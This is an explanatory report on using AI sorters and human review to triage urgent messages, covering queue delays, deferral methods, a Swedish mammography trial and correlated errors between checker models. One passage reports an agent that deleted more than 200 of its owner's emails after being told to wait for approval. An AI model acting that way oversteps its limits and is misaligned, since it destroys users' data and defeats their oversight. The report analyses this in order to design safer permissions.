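Suppose 10,000 journal messages a month mention eviction and 1,500 of them are urgent. If the sorter's recall on these is the same as its overall 79.7%, it misses about 305. A fixed rule that sends every message about eviction to the front of the queue misses only the urgent ones whose topic the software doesn't recognise, perhaps because of spelling. If that happens with 5% of them, the rule misses 75, but people have to read 8,500 messages early that could have waited. Fixed rules suit topics where missing an urgent message would be terrible and there are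 few enough messages to read them all.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a topic that companies handle this way. US law requires online services to report apparent cases once they know of them, so staff don't have to predict what the user will do next. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many per quarter as its violence referrals. The type of rule can't explain the whole gap, because the material is easier to recognise than credible threats and may also be more common.

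Even under a fixed rule, scores help in deciding what to look at first. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a classifier that gives each image a risk score. In OpenAI's early internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this restates the same result, because finding the same number among about half as many images roughly doubles the precision.

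A rule that looks fixed may still depend on a classifier's score. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI partly relies on software to predict who is under 18 and gives no figures for how often the software mistakes adults for minors. The rule also misses every teenager whom the software takes for an adult. Rules based on the size of a payment, or on whether an action can be undone, don't have this weakness.

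### Actions that nobody can undo

Changing a label from "urgent" to "routine" takes a second, and so does changing it back, provided the software keeps a history. Deleting a message, paying out money or sending a claimant the wrong decision is harder to undo. Suppose an AI selects 200 emails for removal and is right about 99% of them, which leaves two mistakes. If it archived those two, the owner can search for them when she notices, but if it deleted them permanently, she may have lost the only copies.

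Deletion needs approval beforehand because it can't be undone. Relabelling usually doesn't, unless the wrong label could cause permanent harm. If software removes the red flag from a claimant's message, a case manager can restore it on Monday, but the claimant may already have spent the weekend without shelter. Software should therefore also need approval before it lowers a message's priority enough to delay it past its time limit.

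Asking an AI to wait for approval is not enough, as Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, discovered in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email and, according to TechBriefly (2026), told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she said it was humbling to tell the agent to confirm with her first and then watch it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

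The details come from Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only an attempt to delete the emails. The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her suggestion that the main inbox was too large. When a long session fills the space an agent has for text, the software compresses the earlier text. If the compressed version left out her instruction to wait, the agent would have continued as though she had never given it.

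Her instruction was given in a conversation and did not remove the agent's ability to delete emails. It is safer to give the agent an account that can read and label mail but not delete it. The agent can then put emails it suggests deleting in a holding folder, which the mail software empties only after a person approves. If nobody answers, the emails stay there, even if the agent forgets an instruction.

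An owner approving 200 deletions one at a time would probably approve most of the mistaken ones, much as the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A single list grouped by sender is easier to read properly. If 150 of the 200 were newsletters, the owner could approve those in a few seconds and concentrate on the other 50.

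## How oversight work grows with volume

One person can look through a list of 200 emails in a few minutes, but the Universal Credit journal receives about 2 million messages a month. Whether it is practical for an organisation to have people check its sorter depends on how many items they read and how that number changes when more mail arrives.

Suppose each message takes two minutes, one to read it and one to record a decision, and a full-time employee works 150 hours a month. At DWP's volume, reviewing every message would take about 444 staff, and reviewing only the estimated 104,180 flagged messages would take about 23. If the software handled every message and staff reviewed only a random sample of 1,400 unflagged ones, that would take about 47 hours, or a third of one person's month.

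| What people read | Staff at 2 million messages a month | Staff at 20 million | Missed urgent messages that nobody reads, at 2 million | The same, at 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 444 | 4,444 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged messages only | 23 | 232 | 4,060 | 40,600 |
| A random 1,400 unflagged messages | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4,057 | 40,597 |

Most of the 444 people would be needed to answer claimants anyway, and their work counts as oversight only where software could otherwise handle the mail alone. The work of reviewing only uncertain items also grows in proportion to volume, and the reduction in staff can be small. If the journal's staff had to read 73% of messages, the share clinicians would have had to review with the logistic regression for Medicaid patients, the work would take 324 people.

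An organisation that wants to know its error rate can keep its sample the same size as the mail grows, because the sample's precision depends almost entirely on how many messages people read. But if it wants to limit the number of people harmed, it has to read more as volume rises. Certifying fewer than 1,000 misses a month takes 5,700 checks that find no misses. At ten times the volume, it takes about 57,000, which is work for 13 people.

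Sampling each group and each new version separately also adds work. A sorter with eight categories, two languages and a new model version every quarter needs 64 samples a year. At 300 messages per sample, reviewing them takes 640 hours, about a third of one person's year. That is much less time than reading all the mail would take, but some combinations may not have 300 messages. If only 200 messages about domestic abuse arrive in the less common language before the next update, staff would do better to read them all.

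### Why delay grows faster than volume

These staffing figures assume that work arrives evenly, which it never does. Messages come in bunches and some take much longer than others, so a reviewer falls behind and catches up only when the mail slackens. The busier the reviewer is on average, the less slack there is for catching up. In the simplest queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and handling times, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a message is

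u / (1 − u) handling times

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At two minutes a message, a reviewer can handle at most 30 an hour.

| Messages arriving per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait in handling times | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 19 | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 99 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

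When volume rises 19%, from 24 to 28.5 messages an hour, the wait becomes nearly five times as long. At 33 an hour the queue keeps growing, and the reviewer ends an eight-hour day with about 24 more unread messages than in the morning. If staff are idle for a fifth of the day, that idle time may be the only thing keeping waits short, and a manager who fills it with more mail may lengthen them.

In real queues, the wait halves if every message takes exactly two minutes and lengthens if half the week's mail arrives on Monday morning. Sharing a queue shortens waits a great deal. If ten reviewers take messages from one list and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is a little over one minute instead of 18, because someone is usually about to become free. Sending messages to the claimant's own case manager, as the journal does, loses much of this advantage. The case manager may know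 the history but may also be unavailable.

False alarms take up reviewers' time just as real emergencies do. A reviewer who handles only flagged messages might receive 27 an hour. At the journal's precision of 15.3%, about four of those would be urgent, and they would wait 18 minutes on average behind earlier messages. If a better sorter caught the same urgent messages with half as many flags, the reviewer would be busy 45% of the time and the average wait would fall to under two minutes. Lowering the threshold enough to add 10% more flags would instead raise the average wait to over three hours, delaying the urgent messages the sorter already caught in order to catch a few more.

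Putting flagged messages first avoids most of this and, when flags are rare, adds little to the wait for the rest. Suppose a case manager reads all messages and is busy 95% of the time. If messages are read in order of arrival, they wait 38 minutes on average. If the sorter flags 5% of them and those go first, the flagged messages wait two minutes and the others 40. If it flags half, the flagged messages wait about four minutes and the others 72. Priority ordering shifts waiting from some messages to others without reducing the total, and urgent messages that the sorter missed wait longer.

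When mail arrives faster than staff can read it, the lowest-ranked messages go unread. Flagged messages still get an answer within minutes, so a dashboard that tracks response times for urgent messages shows no problem, even as the message about having "nowere to sleep tonight" moves further down the list every hour. Inboxes are commonly set to raise a message's priority as it ages, so that anything unread after a day goes ahead of new mail. This guarantees that a message will be read only if there is enough staff time. In a lasting shortage, nearly every message waits long enough to be moved up, and the list returns to order of arrival.

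### Spending limited review time

The threshold formula is valid only if a reviewer is always free. When time is short, the organisation can rank items by the expected benefit of reviewing them and work down the list until time runs out. That benefit is p × r × M minus the cost of the review, where, as before, p is the chance that an item needs attention, r is the reviewer's catch rate and M is the cost of a miss.

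Suppose 1,000 messages arrive on an ordinary day and staff have time to read 500 of them.

| Chance that a message is urgent | Messages on an ordinary day | Read | Messages on a day with twice the mail | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

On the ordinary day, staff read every message with at least a 2% chance of being urgent, and the messages they leave unread include about five urgent ones. On the busy day, they stop partway through the 5% group and leave about 23 urgent messages unread. The volume of mail has doubled, but the number of unread urgent messages has more than quadrupled, although nobody changed the threshold in the software.

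The table also shows that an extra hour of staff time, enough to review 30 messages, would reach 0.3 more urgent messages on the ordinary day and 1.5 more on the busy one. Economists call the value of a little more of a scarce resource its shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best way to divide tasks among people and models with fixed workloads uses such prices. Each task goes to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy on it, after subtracting a price for their time.

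With one reviewer and one AI, this means giving the reviewer the items on which they have the greatest advantage over the AI, which are often different from the items the AI is least sure about. A message that the AI misreads but a case manager would understand at once should take priority over one that is ambiguous to everybody. Wu and colleagues found that their method beat random assignment on every dataset, but random assignment is a weak baseline, and most of the "agents" were software classifiers. They also found that holding tasks until 100 had arrived and assigning them together reduced errors modestly. An inbox can get that benefit each morning without adding delay, since messages that came in overnight have already waited.

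Fixed workloads still don't account for the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the delay that each referral causes to everything behind it. Its software sends a question to an expert, instead of releasing a language model's answer, only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting. The waiting cost rises as the queue grows, so an answer has to be less reliable before the software refers it. With the costs used in the experiments, the software never refers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. That threshold assumes a wrong answer costs only four times as much as a review, and it would be far too low for messages about suicide.

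The harder problem is that the software gets feedback on the model's answer only when it refers the question to an expert, and only after the expert reviews it. If a few early answers are correct, software that relies on simple averages may stop referring that kind of question, and so never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore set the estimate of the model's accuracy lower than the results so far suggest, until enough reviews have come back. On medical exam questions, a small model was right only 79% of the time even when it gave the same answer 20 times out of 20. Treating the rate of agreement as the probability that the answer was right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method.

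No people took part in these experiments, and the simulated experts never made mistakes. The simulation also drew every question from the same mix, which matters more for an inbox. If a payment run fails, the journal will get more messages, and a larger share of them will be from people with no money for food. Software designed for a fixed mix would require a higher score for review just when a larger share of messages need it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) lets both the number of posts and the amount of review time vary, which is closer to how a platform works.

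Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as a function of how much work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests software on experts whose availability and accuracy change over time. An organisation that followed the threshold formula would send a tired reviewer fewer items, so some messages would no longer qualify for review. A break or a second shift would do more to help the people who wrote those messages.

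### A randomised trial with mammograms

The best test of assigning human effort by an AI score comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or above.

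Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,000 women in a mammography screening trial. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the standard group's 83,231. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and both groups had a false positive rate of 1.5%. The difference in cancers found was not quite statistically significant at that stage (p = 0.052). In the full trial, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and AI reduced readings by 44.2%.

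Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%. The result is good evidence that the AI procedure was not much worse than standard screening, but little evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

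Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This improvement follows from the figures for screen-detected and interval cancers (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%), so it isn't a separate benefit. About two-thirds of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening and the rest from the slightly lower number of interval cancers. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the AI group was mostly finding harmless ones.

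MASAI is impressive, but it doesn't support leaving items unread. A radiologist looked at every woman's images, and the saving came from dropping the second reading for about nine women in ten. Because one reading always remained, the saving could hardly have exceeded 50%, and the remaining work still grows with the number of women. An inbox usually has only one reader per message. If the journal copied the trial, with one person reading every message and two reading the top tenth, it would need 489 staff instead of 444. MASAI didn't test going from one reader to none. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, but that study also used mammograms.

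Text differs from mammograms in several ways that probably matter. The images in MASAI came from one type of machine and showed standard views, whereas claimants write in their own words and can change them to get a faster reply. The software's developers could learn from more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. No comparable test confirms urgency, and clinicians rating the same home health readings agreed only about 60% of the time. In earlier studies, the top tenth of scores contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening. For the Medicaid messages, reaching a similar recall meant flagging 73% of them, even at the best threshold.

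The radiologists were unusual too. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 cases a year, and those with two years' experience or less could not read alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates tasks like this, in which software points to something in an image, from those in which a clinician combines unstructured information into a judgement. Deciding what "I won't be here" means is mainly the second kind of task. A team running an inbox could still use the same method, by randomly assigning claimants to two ways of ordering the work and counting the serious harm discovered later.

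### A second AI as the first checker

A second AI could check the unflagged messages if people can't read them all. Suppose it checks all 1,895,820, catches half of the 4,060 urgent messages the first one missed, and wrongly flags 1% of the non-urgent ones. It would pass about 20,900 messages to staff, roughly one in ten of them urgent. Reading these would take five people, compared with 421 to read every unflagged message. Such a checker can also be more accurate than the people it replaces. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved.

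About 2,030 urgent messages would still get past both models, and whether "half" is realistic depends on how similar their mistakes are. If the models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of urgent messages, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together), then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The journal's sorter misses 20.3%. A checker with the same miss rate would catch about 80% of the sorter's misses if their misses were uncorrelated (φ = 0), but only 49% if φ were 0.39.

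*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had also labelled. A panel of k models with average correlation φ carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, or 2.2 for these nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the panel's majority.

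Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided the human labellers. If 45 out of 100 people choose an answer, it is hardly a serious mistake for nine models to choose it too. But the difficulty of the pairs explained only a small part of the correlation's effect on accuracy. Human labellers also share mistakes, though fewer of them, and the same measure for them was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

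Other studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product descriptions and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families, so a different company's model is a better checker than the same model with a new prompt, but it is still far from independent. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did outperform its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Upgrading both the sorter and the checker may therefore reduce the number of misses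 but make the remaining ones more likely to get past both.

Choosing models that write differently may help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the answers of 38 models compressed together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. The most dissimilar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

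A checker also has to be good at finding errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model checking itself. This is a small study by one author, who had to exclude a batch of results of doubtful origin, but it gives no reason to expect a cheap second model to catch most of what the first one missed.

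How an organisation combines the models matters as much as which ones it picks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. An inbox can instead send a message to a person if any model flags it, though this produces more false alarms, which lengthen the queue.

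To find out how much two models overlap, the organisation needs messages that people labelled without seeing either model's output. Suppose a random sample contains 200 urgent messages, with these results.

| | Checker flags it | Checker misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter flags it | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Sorter misses it | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The checker misses 22 of the 40 messages that the sorter misses, or 55%, although it misses only 20% overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about eight messages. Because the 55% is based on only 40 messages, the true figure could be from about 40% to 70%.

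Estimating the total from the overlap between the flags, without human labels, would badly underestimate it, even if people confirmed every flag. Ecologists use this method to estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. Each model found 160 urgent messages and 142 were the same, which gives an estimated total of 160 × 160 / 142, or about 180. The models found 178 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only two. But the method assumes that being caught once makes a fish neither easier nor harder to catch again, and the two models tend to catch and miss the same messages. A message about having nowhere to sleep is easy for both to catch or, if misspelled, hard for both. Asking a third model to label the sample has the same flaw, because it will tend to mark a shared mistake as correct.

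If 1% of messages are urgent, reviewers need to label about 20,000 randomly chosen messages to find 200 urgent ones, which takes roughly 670 hours. That is a lot for a spot check, but far less than the work of the 421 people a month whom the checker is supposed to replace.
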